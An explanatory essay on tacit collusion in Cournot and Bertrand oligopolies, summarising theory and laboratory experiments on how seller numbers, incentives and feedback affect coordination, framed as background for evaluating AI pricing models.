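# When separately trained AI models coordinate without communicating: what oligopoly experiments predict and what evaluators should test

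## Background: how sellers can coordinate without talking

Tacit coordination, which economists more often call tacit collusion, occurs when sellers hold prices above the competitive level, or output below it, without communicating or agreeing to do so. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects its rivals to retaliate if it does not. Experimenters have put people in the role of sellers since at least the early 1960s. More recently they have used computer programs and, in the last few years, large language models. Because several companies build these models, competing firms may hand their pricing to models from different makers. Two models are separately trained if they come from different training runs and had no contact before competing in the market, although their training text may overlap. The older experiments with people offer predictions about how such models will behave towards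 each other.

In explicit collusion, sellers meet or exchange messages to settle on a price or on who gets which customers. The resulting prices can look the same as under tacit collusion, which is why Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, use "collusion" for both, while granting that "tacit coordination" might suit lawyers better. Under competition law, collusion is usually illegal only if the firms made an agreement, because courts want evidence that they did not arrive at their prices independently. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that the evidence that convinces courts is almost always an act of communication.

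### Two kinds of market and three benchmarks

In a Cournot market, sellers choose quantities, and total output sets the price. Suppose the price is 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers choose their outputs at the same time. If the rival makes q units, a seller that makes x units earns x(99 − q − x), which is largest when x is half of 99 − q. Both sellers meet this condition only when each makes 33 units. The price is then 34, and each seller earns 1,089. This is the Nash benchmark, the outcome of a single round in which each seller does the best it can given what the other does.

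Both sellers could earn more. A monopolist who owned both firms would make 49.5 units in total and sell them at 50.50. At this joint-profit maximum, sellers who split the output evenly would each make 24.75 units and earn a profit of 1,225. At the competitive (or Walrasian) outcome, the opposite extreme, price equals marginal cost, so the sellers make 99 units in total, sell them at 1 and earn no profit. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) point out in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that each seller maximises its profit relative to the others at the competitive outcome, and that sellers who copy whoever earned most in the last round may drift towards it.

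In a Bertrand market the sellers choose prices and buyers respond. If the goods are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, so at any price above 1 either seller could take the whole market by charging a cent less. The Nash price is therefore 1 and profits are zero, even with only two sellers. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because, as Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) note, it does not match observations of real markets.

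The paradox weakens when the goods differ, because a seller that charges a little more keeps some of its customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested their pricing programs in such a market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The Nash price in that market is already about 47 percent above cost, and full collusion roughly doubles that margin. A price well above cost is therefore not a sign of coordination by itself, and has to be compared with the Nash price in the same market.

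### When the threat of retaliation is enough

When both sellers in the Cournot market make 24.75 units, either can gain by making more. The best output against a rival who makes 24.75 is 37.125 units, which earns 1,378 in that round and leaves the rival with 919. In a market that opens only once, both sellers see this and neither holds its output at 24.75.

When sellers compete repeatedly, one that stops cooperating risks retaliation in later rounds. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied the simplest form of retaliation, in which sellers cooperate until one deviates and then all play the one-round Nash equilibrium forever. Whether this deters a seller depends on how much it values later profit. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value now of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller with δ = 0.9 is indifferent between 90 now and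 100 next round. If money earns interest at a rate R per round, then δ = 1/(1+R). A chance that the market closes after each round also lowers δ, because later profit may never arrive. Experimenters can try to set a language model's patience in words. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, wrote a longer or shorter time horizon into each model's instructions.

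Write πC for a seller's profit per round at the joint-profit maximum, πD for its profit in the round in which it deviates, and πN for its Nash profit. Holding back for ever is worth

πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC/(1 − δ).

Deviating now and living with Nash play afterwards is worth

πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

The numerator is the one-off gain from deviating. With two sellers, the fraction is (1,378 − 1,225)/(1,378 − 1,089) = 153/289, or about 0.53.

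For n sellers the three profits are πN = 99²/(n+1)², πC = 99²/4n and πD = 99²(n+1)²/16n². The 99² cancels, so neither the size of the market nor the level of cost matters, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n+1)²/((n+1)² + 4n).

The table shows the profits per seller for two to five sellers and the lowest discount factor that sustains the joint-profit maximum. The last column shows this discount factor for a Bertrand market with identical goods, which Ivaldi and colleagues derive as 1 − 1/n for n sellers.

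| Sellers | Nash profit | Joint-maximum profit | Best one-round deviation | Lowest δ, Cournot | Lowest δ, Bertrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,089 | 1,225 | 1,378 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 613 | 817 | 1,089 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 392 | 613 | 957 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 272 | 490 | 882 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Restraint becomes harder to sustain in both markets as the number of sellers grows, but the difficulty grows much faster in the Bertrand market. A Bertrand seller that undercuts the others takes all their customers, so with five sellers it multiplies its profit by five for one round. In a Cournot market with five sellers, a seller that abandons restraint less than doubles its profit.

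These thresholds depend on the punishment as well as on the market. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, works through a harsher scheme called carrot and stick. After a deviation, all the sellers flood the market for one round, at a loss, and then go back to holding output down. If a seller doesn't take part in the flooding, the punishment continues. In the two-seller example, each seller makes about 153 units in the punishment round, which drives the price to zero, and each loses 153. The scheme lowers the threshold from 0.53 to 0.11. It is hard to use in practice because sellers who have never spoken would all have to understand that a sudden flood is a one-round penalty and that they should go back to holding output down afterwards.

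Below the Cournot threshold, sellers cannot sustain the full joint-profit maximum by threatening Nash play, but they can still coordinate partially. For example, two sellers with δ = 0.2 can sustain 30 units each and earn 1,170 each, compared with 1,089 under Nash play and 1,225 at the joint maximum. In a Bertrand market with identical goods, partial coordination is not possible below the threshold, and the price falls to cost.

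The condition can also be written as a ceiling on the interest rate per round, equal to (πC − πN)/(πD − πC). Hanaki and Masiliūnas call this ratio the Friedman index and use it to measure the incentive to collude. It is 0.89 for two Cournot sellers and 0.64 for four, so four sellers can sustain the monopoly outcome as long as the interest rate per round is below 64 percent. Firms that reset prices daily and borrow at 5 percent a year are far below that ceiling. Taken literally, the formula implies that about 29,000 such firms could sustain the monopoly outcome if each could see a deviation at once. Nobody expects that many firms to coordinate, so although patience is a constraint in some experiments, something else must determine whether sellers coordinate when they are patient enough.

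### Which outcome, out of many

Part of the trouble is that patient players can sustain too many outcomes in a repeated game, as a family of results known as the folk theorem shows. In the version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player more than the others could force it down to. With three or more players, the result also needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the Cournot example, a seller can always earn zero by producing nothing, and a rival can hold it to zero by flooding the market, so any feasible pair of positive profits qualifies. Both sellers could earn 1,225, or one could earn 1,100 and the other 1,350. They could also each earn 500, far below the Nash profit, or simply play Nash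 in every round.

The theorem shows that coordination without an outside enforcer is consistent with self-interest. It gives no reason to expect coordination in a particular market and doesn't identify which of the sustainable outcomes the sellers will reach, so those questions are left to experiments. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their advice to regulators, writing that theory "says little" on how an industry settles on a collusive equilibrium, "and on which one".

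Sellers may also coordinate through something the profit formulas ignore, a focal point, which is an option that players pick because each expects the others to find it obvious. Two people who cannot talk are much more likely to choose 25 units than the exact joint-profit maximum of 24.75, and they lose almost no profit by doing so, since each still earns 1,225. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that an obvious price or division of the market becomes harder to find as the number of sellers grows, particularly when they are unequal, though they add that economists have written little about this.

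Focal points also make experiments harder to interpret. In a four-seller market that experimenters have often used, joint profit is highest at 10 units each, and the competitive outcome is 20 units each. Participants often choose both numbers. Hanaki and Masiliūnas observe that no one can tell whether these choices reflect collusion and competition or a preference for round numbers. In some of their own markets, they relabelled the options so that the outcomes they were studying no longer fell on round numbers.

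Theory and behaviour also differ when the players know which round is the last. Suppose the Cournot market runs for exactly 20 rounds. In round 20, each seller makes 33 units whatever has happened before, because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in round 19 can then change round 20, so each makes 33 in round 19 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Because this market has only one Nash outcome per round, standard theory allows no collusive equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Yet people often cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged in 1986.

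One explanation is doubt about the other player. If there is a small chance that a rival will cooperate until provoked, whether or not that is profitable, then even a calculating seller has reason to cooperate for a while to keep the rival cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this explanation brings back the earlier problem of too many possible outcomes. A theorist can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other, even if its probability is arbitrarily small. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what sellers believe about one another, and those beliefs are hard to guess from first principles when the sellers are separately trained models.

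### Measuring coordination

To compare markets of different sizes, researchers need a common scale. Calvano and colleagues use

Δ = (average profit per seller − πN)/(πM − πN),

where πM is profit per seller at the joint-profit maximum, the quantity written πC above. They call it the average profit gain; "collusion index" is the more descriptive name. It is 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the joint-profit maximum. Two Cournot sellers who make 30 units each and earn 1,170 score (1,170 − 1,089)/(1,225 − 1,089), about 0.6. The index falls below zero when sellers compete harder than Nash, and at the competitive outcome in this example it is −8. That lopsidedness matters when someone averages over many markets, because one price war can cancel several successful cartels.

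A high index is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because profits can rise without any seller holding back to avoid punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier trial-and-error programs that restricted output even when they had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, so these programs had probably just failed to learn which output was most profitable for them.

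For the same reason, "the two models reached the same equilibrium" can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

Two sellers take **the same action** when both make 25 units or both charge the same price. This is the easiest thing to observe but the least informative, because two sellers at the Nash output of 33 also match without coordinating. Sellers can also coordinate without matching. Of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, only 28 percent ended with both programs charging the same constant price, yet the average collusion index over all the sessions was 0.85. In the Cournot example, outputs of 23 and 26.5 add up to the monopoly total and leave both sellers better off than at Nash, although the smaller seller would need a discount factor of about 0.78 to accept its share.

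**The same repeated-game strategy.** A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Two sellers might each make 24.75 units for a hundred rounds, even though one would respond to a deviation with Nash play forever and the other would punish it for only one round. An observer could not tell from those hundred rounds that their strategies differ, because their records are identical.

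In a **jointly profitable outcome sustained by expected reactions**, the sellers earn more than at Nash, and each holds back because of what it expects the others to do if it stops. Their actions and strategies may differ, as long as each seller's strategy makes restraint worthwhile for the others. This is close to Harrington's definition of collusion, which is based on the link between a firm's conduct today and its rivals' conduct tomorrow, not on high prices. To show that such an outcome exists, an experimenter has to force one seller to cut its price for a round, then check whether the others retaliate and whether the retaliation costs the deviator more than it gained. If a rival stays at 24.75 units, the other seller could earn 1,378 in every round by deviating, so the high profits last only until it notices this.

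## Markets with two to five human sellers

In the laboratory, sellers who cannot talk rarely hold output down once there are more than two or three of them. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran the experiment that later studies usually start from. They put 84 people into Cournot markets with two, three, four or five identical sellers, six markets of each size, and kept each group together for 25 rounds. The sellers knew the demand and the costs. After each round they learned their rivals' total output, but not each rival's output.

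The title is a reply to the economist Reinhard Selten, who argued in a 1973 theory paper that "four are few and six are many". Selten's firms could sign binding output quotas, and he asked whether all of them would want to join. The Cournot example from the previous section illustrates the answer. Suppose every firm but one signs, and the members fix their quotas before the outsider chooses its output. The outsider then earns 613, however many firms have signed. If every firm signs, each also earns 613 when there are four firms, but only 490 when there are five, so a fifth firm does better by staying out if the other four sign. Participants in the experiments by Huck and colleagues could not sign binding quotas, and coordination broke down at a smaller number of firms than in Selten's theory.

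The table shows total output in rounds 17 to 25, relative to Nash output. The third column converts each ratio into a collusion index. This conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes the demand and cost of the earlier example and that output stayed constant at its average. The last column gives the Friedman index, the previous section's measure of the incentive to collude, which equals 4n/(n+1)² for n Cournot sellers.

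| Sellers | Output relative to Nash | Approximate collusion index | Markets classed as collusive | Friedman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 2 of 6 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0 of 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.02 | −0.1 | 0 of 6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.4 | 0 of 6 | 0.56 |

Huck and colleagues classified each market by whether its total output was closest to the joint-profit maximum, the Nash equilibrium or the competitive outcome. Even among the duopolies, only two of the six markets were collusive by this measure, so the average of 0.91 combines collusive and non-collusive markets.

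These samples are very small. If three sellers colluded as often as the duopolies did, in one market out of three, a sample of six markets would still show no collusion about 9 percent of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that two sellers differ from four or five, because the average ratios rise steadily with each added seller. It provides little evidence about where between two and four sellers the change occurs, or how often duopolies collude.

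### Why the discount factor does not explain it

The theory in the previous section predicts that coordination gets only slightly harder with more sellers. The lowest discount factor that sustains the joint-profit maximum in a Cournot market rises from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.64 with five.

This difference is small when measured in rounds. In the Cournot example, a duopolist that deviates gains 153 once and then loses 136 in every round of Nash play that follows. With five sellers, the gain is 392 and the loss is 218 per round. If later rounds count as much as earlier ones, the losses cancel the gain after 1.1 rounds with two sellers and 1.8 rounds with five (one divided by the Friedman index). In a 25-round market, the extra 0.7 of a round hardly matters until very near the end.

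A stricter reading of the theory also fails to explain why coordination would appear with two sellers and vanish with four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas point out that experiments of this kind last a fixed number of rounds, so no collusive equilibrium exists for any number of sellers. The theory allows coordination in all 24 markets or in none, depending on how far ahead one assumes the participants reason.

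There is little doubt that tacit coordination falls as the number of sellers rises. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier oligopoly experiments with two new experiments, which had 368 participants in total. It found that tacit coordination falls from two sellers to three and again from three to four. Earlier studies had not established the second drop, and the paper provides evidence for it both when the firms are alike and when they differ. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared Cournot markets with two, four and six sellers and also found that two sellers coordinate more easily without talking. More time doesn't seem to help four sellers coordinate, since Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found that their average output stayed above the Nash level even over 1,200 rounds.

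### Sellers who set prices

The number of sellers also matters when they choose prices. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's experiment, each participant bid a number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder won that amount and the others got nothing, so the Nash equilibrium bid was 2. Pairs kept their bids well above 2, while bids in groups of three and four fell close to 2 after some rounds of learning.

Dufwenberg and Gneezy drew new groups in each of the ten rounds, so nobody could reward or punish a particular rival. The high bids among pairs are therefore not the kind of tacit coordination that depends on retaliation. Part of the effect of group size here may be arithmetic. If each rival has an even chance of bidding above 50, a bid of 50 wins half the time against one rival but only one time in eight against three. Hanaki and Masiliūnas note that the same thing happens whenever the payoff depends on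 the lowest choice in the group, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one low bidder.

Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, asked whether sellers coordinate more when they set prices (Bertrand) or quantities (Cournot). They reanalyzed four earlier studies that had each run both kinds of market under similar procedures, and placed the average price in every market on a scale from 0 at Nash to 1 at the joint-profit maximum. In the oldest study, by Fouraker and Siegel (1963), when sellers did not know their rivals' profits, Cournot duopolies averaged −0.12 and Bertrand duopolies 0.24. With three sellers, the averages fell to −0.24 and 0.09. Across the four studies, price-setters coordinated more in every comparison but one, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

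The Friedman index mostly predicts the opposite effect of market type. In two of the studies, which had four sellers with differentiated goods, it was 0.75 for the Cournot markets and 0.44 for the Bertrand ones. The index also understates the effect of the number of sellers, so it is clearly missing something that matters to human sellers.

One of several explanations Suetens and Potters considered is about measurement. In most of these experiments, the Nash choice lay near the bottom of the permitted range for both quantities and prices, so a careless choice was likely to be too high. Setting too high a quantity looks like fierce competition, whereas setting too high a price looks like collusion. The same mistakes could therefore make participants seem more collusive in a Bertrand market. *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009)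 reports a later experiment that controlled for the position of the Nash choice and still found a difference, so measurement cannot be the full explanation.

Another explanation is that sellers' best replies differ between the two kinds of market. In a Bertrand market with differentiated goods, a seller whose rival raises its price usually does best to raise its own price a little as well. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Quantities in a Cournot market are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one seller cuts output, the other's best reply is to produce more. A rival who thinks only about the current round therefore tends to follow a first cooperative move in a price market but exploit one in a quantity market.

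*Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021) reports that, in games with no fixed end, players cooperated more at first when their actions were strategic substitutes, because cooperating was less risky than with complements. The difference disappeared over the following rounds, as players in the games with complements became more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.

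### Holding the incentives fixed

Adding a seller to a Cournot market gives each seller one more person to coordinate with. It also makes deviating more tempting (the Friedman index falls) and moves the important outputs to different places in the range of options, where they may be more or less focal. Hanaki and Masiliūnas set out to separate the first change from the other two.

They did it by altering how much rivals' output affects a seller's price. Seller i's price was

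pᵢ = 81 − (qᵢ + θ × the total output of its rivals),

with a cost of 1 per unit. In the usual Cournot market θ is 1, however many sellers there are. In what they call the normalised markets, θ was 3/(n − 1), which is 3 with two sellers, 1.5 with three and 1 with four. What mattered to a seller was then three times the average output of its rivals. A duopolist had one rival whose output counted triple, and so faced the same payoffs as a seller with three ordinary rivals who all made that amount.

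Each seller produces 80/(2 + θ(n − 1)) at the Nash equilibrium, 80/(2 + 2θ(n − 1)) at the joint-profit maximum and 80/(1 + θ(n − 1)) at the competitive outcome. Because θ(n − 1) is always 3, these outputs are 16, 10 and 20 for every market size, compared with 26.7, 20 and 40 in the usual two-seller market. The Friedman index also stays at 0.64, its value in the usual four-seller market.

The experiment was much larger than the one by Huck and colleagues. Its 360 participants played 20 rounds with the same partners. It had 18 and 15 markets in the two standard treatments and 24 to 48 in each normalised one.

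| Treatment | Sellers | Choice range | Friedman index | Output relative to Nash | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0–50 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 340 |
| Standard | 4 | 0–50 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 230 |
| Normalised | 2 | 8–24 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 387 |
| Normalised | 3 | 8–24 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 371 |
| Normalised | 4 | 8–24 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 372 |

The number effect appeared again in the standard markets, but not in average output or profit in the normalised markets. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that incentives or focal options cause the effect, not the number of sellers by itself. They suggest that competition authorities should look more at how a merger changes incentives than at how many firms remain.

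The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the advice to authorities puts more weight on incentives than the design justifies. The two four-seller treatments had the same payoff formula, since θ was 1 in both, and differed only in the range of outputs on offer and the labels on the options. Yet output fell from 1.30 times Nash to 1.00, and profit rose from 230 to 372. The temptation to deviate was the same in both treatments, so it can't explain the change.

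The range of outputs sellers can choose from can produce a number effect by itself. A seller choosing at random between 0 and 50 makes 25 units on average. With two sellers that is 0.94 times Nash output, which looks mildly collusive, and with four it is 1.56 times Nash, which looks like a price war. Hanaki and Masiliūnas applied a more reasonable model, quantal response equilibrium, in which players tend towards the better options but make mistakes, mostly ones that lose little profit, and expect others to do the same. At an error rate close to the one that best fits their data, the model gives average outputs of 26.8 for two sellers and 20.6 for four. These are 1.00 and 1.29 times Nash, compared with 1.02 and 1.30 for the participants. The model matches the standard number effect almost exactly, even though none of its sellers try to coordinate.

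Individual choices fit this reading. In the standard treatments, the average participant chose an output closer to the collusive level than to the Nash level in 5.2 of 20 rounds with one rival and in 5.1 rounds with three. Average output differed because the larger markets had more choices near or above the competitive level.

The labels on the options also affected output. Participants in the normalised markets saw the outputs 8 to 24 as the numbers 0 to 16. Higher numbers meant higher output for half of them and lower output for the other half. Many participants favoured the option called "10", which stood for 18 units under the first labelling and 14 under the second. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that three-seller markets produced 1.07 times Nash output with the first labelling and 0.92 times with the second. Across all the normalised markets, reversing the labels changed the ratio by 0.09,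 while going from two sellers to four changed it by a statistically insignificant 0.02. A researcher who used only one labelling could have reported the sellers as competitive or collusive depending on which quantity was called "10".

Even after the rescaling, participants made collusive choices more often in markets with fewer sellers. They did so in 5.8 of 20 rounds with two sellers, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. Competitive choices were also common in the two-seller markets, so the average did not change. Hanaki and Masiliūnas think this may be noise, because a single rival's output varies more than the average of three and so makes extreme replies profitable more often. They allow that some pairs may really have colluded.

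### Doubt about the other players

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also kept incentives fixed while varying group size, and found a large effect. They used a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays a player more in the moment, but everyone does better if all cooperate. In their baseline version, players earned 14 each if everybody cooperated and 10 if nobody did, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Otherwise, payoffs depended on the share of the other players who cooperated, so the temptation to be the first to defect was the same in a pair as in a group of nine. The lowest discount factor that could sustain cooperation was 0.5 at every group size.

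Each game ran in continuous time and ended at a random moment, after 60 seconds on average. In three sessions with 24 participants each, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.57 in pairs to 0.13 in groups of nine. All members often cooperated in groups of two or three, but hardly ever in groups of four or more.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, the risk that comes from not knowing which strategy the others have adopted. Suppose each of the other players has probability p of cooperating until somebody defects, and otherwise defects from the start. Cooperation lasts only if all N − 1 of them belong to the first type, which has probability p^(N−1). If p is 0.8, that is 80 percent in a pair, 51 percent in a group of four and 17 percent in a group of nine. In the baseline game, starting out cooperatively pays if

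p^(N−1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

A player who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of cooperating needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 in a pair, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.996 in a group of nine for cooperation to be worthwhile. The standard threshold, which doesn't allow for this doubt, is 0.5 for all three group sizes.

The theory ranks the group sizes correctly but overstates how easily they cooperate. Games continued with probability 0.9983 from one tenth of a second to the next. At that discount factor, a player in a group of four should cooperate even if each of the others has only a 12 percent chance of doing so. If people need a full second to react, the figure rises to about 26 percent. That still seems a modest amount of trust, yet groups of four failed to cooperate.

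The two experiments probably don't contradict each other, even though both held incentives fixed and only one found that the number of sellers mattered. Strategic uncertainty can only destroy coordination that would otherwise have existed. Sellers in the normalised duopolies produced 0.98 of Nash output on average, so there was very little coordination for a third or fourth seller to disrupt. Similarly, when Martínez-Martínez and Normann raised the gain from defecting, cooperation was lower to begin with and group size mattered less.

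In another version of the dilemma, players could choose any degree of cooperation with a slider, which is closer to choosing a quantity. Small groups cooperated much less than they did with only two options, and each extra player reduced cooperation by only about 1 percentage point, compared with almost 5 points with two options. Martínez-Martínez and Normann had thought a slider might let players build trust gradually, but too few were willing to cooperate first.

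The two explanations may therefore account for different parts of what Huck and colleagues saw. Mistakes and the position of the Nash output could push output above Nash in markets with four or five sellers, even if no one tried to coordinate. Strategic uncertainty may better explain why the only two clearly collusive markets were duopolies.

A fairly simple experiment could test this by setting θ to 1/(n − 1), which would give every market the incentives of an ordinary duopoly, with a Friedman index of 0.89 and the same Nash output for each seller. Hanaki and Masiliūnas instead gave every market the incentives of a four-seller market, in which even pairs coordinated little on average. If four sellers still coordinated less than two with duopoly incentives and the same range and labels, neither temptation nor the position of the options could explain it, and doubt about the other sellers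 would be the more likely cause.

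## What human sellers see, and for how long they play

Sellers with identical costs and incentives can end up at the competitive outcome, the Nash equilibrium or the joint-profit maximum, depending partly on what they learn after each round. Most people in these experiments adjust their last choice by a rule of thumb, and few calculate an equilibrium. The feedback they get limits which rules they can follow.

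### Where simple rules lead

In the two-seller Cournot market from the first section, the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 1 to make. If one seller makes 30 units and the other 36, the price is 34, so the first earns 990 and the second 1,188. If the smaller seller copies the larger one, the price falls to 28 and each earns 972, which is less than the smaller seller earned before copying. If one of them then tries 40 units, it earns 920 and its rival earns 828, which again gives the rival a reason to copy.

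All the sellers get the same price, so the gap between two sellers' profits is (P − c)(q₁ − q₂), where P is the price and c the unit cost. While price exceeds cost, the largest producer earns the most. Sellers that copy whoever earned most therefore settle only at 49.5 units each, where price equals cost. If one seller cuts back from there to 45 units, its profit rises from 0 to 202.50, but its rival, still at 49.5, earns 222.75. The first seller then copies its rival and returns to 49.5 units and zero profit.

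The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that if sellers follow this rule, remember only the last round and occasionally make mistakes, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome, provided the mistakes are rare enough. Bigoni and Fort (2013), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, cite a later proof that imitators with longer memories can settle at any common output between the Nash and competitive levels.

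Sellers who know the demand and the costs can instead choose the best reply to their rivals' previous outputs. Two sellers who start at 49.5 units each would both move to 24.75, then to 37.1, 30.9 and 34.0, approaching the Nash output of 33. But three sellers who start at 20 units each would alternate between 20 and 29.5 forever, and with four sellers the swings would grow. Bigoni and Fort note that the process reaches Nash if each seller sometimes leaves its output unchanged.

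Win-continue, lose-reverse needs no information about rivals. A seller following this rule keeps changing its output in the same direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls. Suppose two sellers at 33 units both cut to 32. Each now earns 1,120 instead of 1,089, so both keep cutting until they pass 25 units and profit starts to fall. Their outputs then fluctuate around the joint-profit maximum, although neither seller has threatened the other or even tracked what the other did.

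This works only if the sellers move at the same time. A seller that alone cuts output from 33 to 32 units earns 1,088, one less than before, and returns to 33, so sellers who take turns settle at the Nash equilibrium. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) explains why sellers who move simultaneously end up moving in the same direction even if they start in opposite ones. When one adds a unit and the other cuts one, the price stays the same, so the seller that cut earns less and reverses direction.

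Copying can also lead to collusion if sellers follow the "exemplary" firm, the one whose output would give the highest joint profit if everybody chose it. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) consider this rule in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*. If one seller makes 30 and the other makes 36, the exemplary firm is the one making 30, because two sellers at 30 earn 1,170 each and two at 36 earn 972 each. The larger seller then copies the smaller one, and output falls.

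| Rule | What a seller needs to know | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most profitable seller | Each rival's output and profit | Competitive outcome |
| Best reply | Rivals' total output, demand and cost | Nash, if it converges |
| Copy the exemplary seller | Each rival's output, demand and cost | Joint-profit maximum |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | Its own output and profit | Joint-profit maximum, or Nash if sellers take turns |

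### Seeing rivals' actions and seeing their profits

Economists had long expected detailed information about rivals to help sellers collude. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion, so sellers who can see each other's actions should be better able to punish a deviation. Vega-Redondo's result suggests that this information could instead make sellers compete more, since they can copy the most profitable rival only if they know who it is.

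Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, tested these predictions against each other. They put 96 people into groups of four that sold differentiated goods for 40 rounds. Half the groups chose quantities and half chose prices. Everyone knew the demand and the costs and had an on-screen calculator for working out a best reply. After each round, some groups learned only the average action of the other sellers, while the rest also saw each rival's action and profit. This made four versions of the experiment, with six groups in each.

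The table gives averages over the last 20 rounds, next to the theoretical benchmarks. The imitation outcome is the result in these markets when sellers copy the most profitable seller. Price stays somewhat above cost in that outcome because the goods differ.

| Sellers choose | Joint-profit maximum | Nash | Imitation outcome | Result with averages only | Result with individual actions and profits |
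|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 49.7 | 74.5 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 83.4 |
| Prices | 151.0 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 |

In the quantity markets, the extra information moved output about three-fifths of the way from the Nash outcome to the imitation outcome. All six groups that had it produced more than any of the six that didn't. If the information had no effect, a complete split in this direction would happen in about one of every 924 experiments. In the better-informed groups, half of the choices were within 10 percent of the previous round's most profitable output, and a third were within 10 percent of the best reply. None of the 24 groups, with either kind of feedback, came close to collusion.

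The price-setters showed no significant difference. Huck and colleagues suggest that imitation looks less attractive in a price market because it usually means cutting one's price, which visibly lowers the profit on each unit. The effect would also be harder to detect in the price markets, where imitation would lower the price only from 39.3 at Nash to 31.8, compared with a fall from 76.5 to 31.8 in the quantity markets. With six groups per version, the experiment could easily miss a shift within that smaller range.

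Sellers in this experiment saw their rivals' actions and profits together, so we can't tell which made them compete harder. Offerman and colleagues separated the two in markets with three sellers. In the first treatment, sellers saw only their rivals' combined output, which was meant to favour best replies. In the second, they saw each rival's output, which was meant to favour following the exemplary firm. In the third, they saw each rival's output and profit, which was meant to favour copying the most profitable firm.

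The results largely agreed with this. In Bigoni and Fort's summary, markets tended to reach the competitive outcome only when sellers saw each other's profits. Collusion was a stable outcome only when sellers saw individual outputs, and with neither kind of information, markets settled only at the Nash equilibrium.

Average output changed less than this pattern might suggest. Huck and colleagues, who describe a 1997 draft of the study, report that output was higher when sellers saw profits than when they saw only the total, but the difference was not significant. Total output was at or below the Nash level throughout. Changes like these can cancel out in an average, because output rises in markets that turn competitive and falls in markets that turn collusive.

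Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, looked for the same distinction across 50 treatments from 18 oligopoly studies, all with at least three sellers. They scored average prices and outputs on a scale like Suetens and Potters's, where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the joint-profit maximum. Treatments in which sellers saw each rival's profit averaged −0.53, and the others averaged about zero.

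The effect of seeing individual actions is less clear. Experimenters who show rivals' profits usually show their actions too, so in a simple comparison, seeing actions seems to make markets slightly more competitive. When Fiala and Suetens controlled for both kinds of feedback, seeing actions raised the score by about 0.5 and seeing profits lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8. When they also controlled for the Friedman index, the effect of actions shrank to 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of profits was still −0.4.

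They then removed the studies designed to test feedback, in case journals had favoured striking results. The effect of profits persisted, but the remaining treatments gave no estimate for individual actions.

Public-goods games, in which people decide how much to pay into a common pot, allow a cleaner comparison because players less often see both each other's actions and each other's profits. Across 71 such studies, seeing what each person gave raised contributions by about 6 percentage points, and seeing what each person earned lowered them by about 12. Seeing actions and seeing profits therefore seem to have opposite effects, but the evidence is much firmer for profits.

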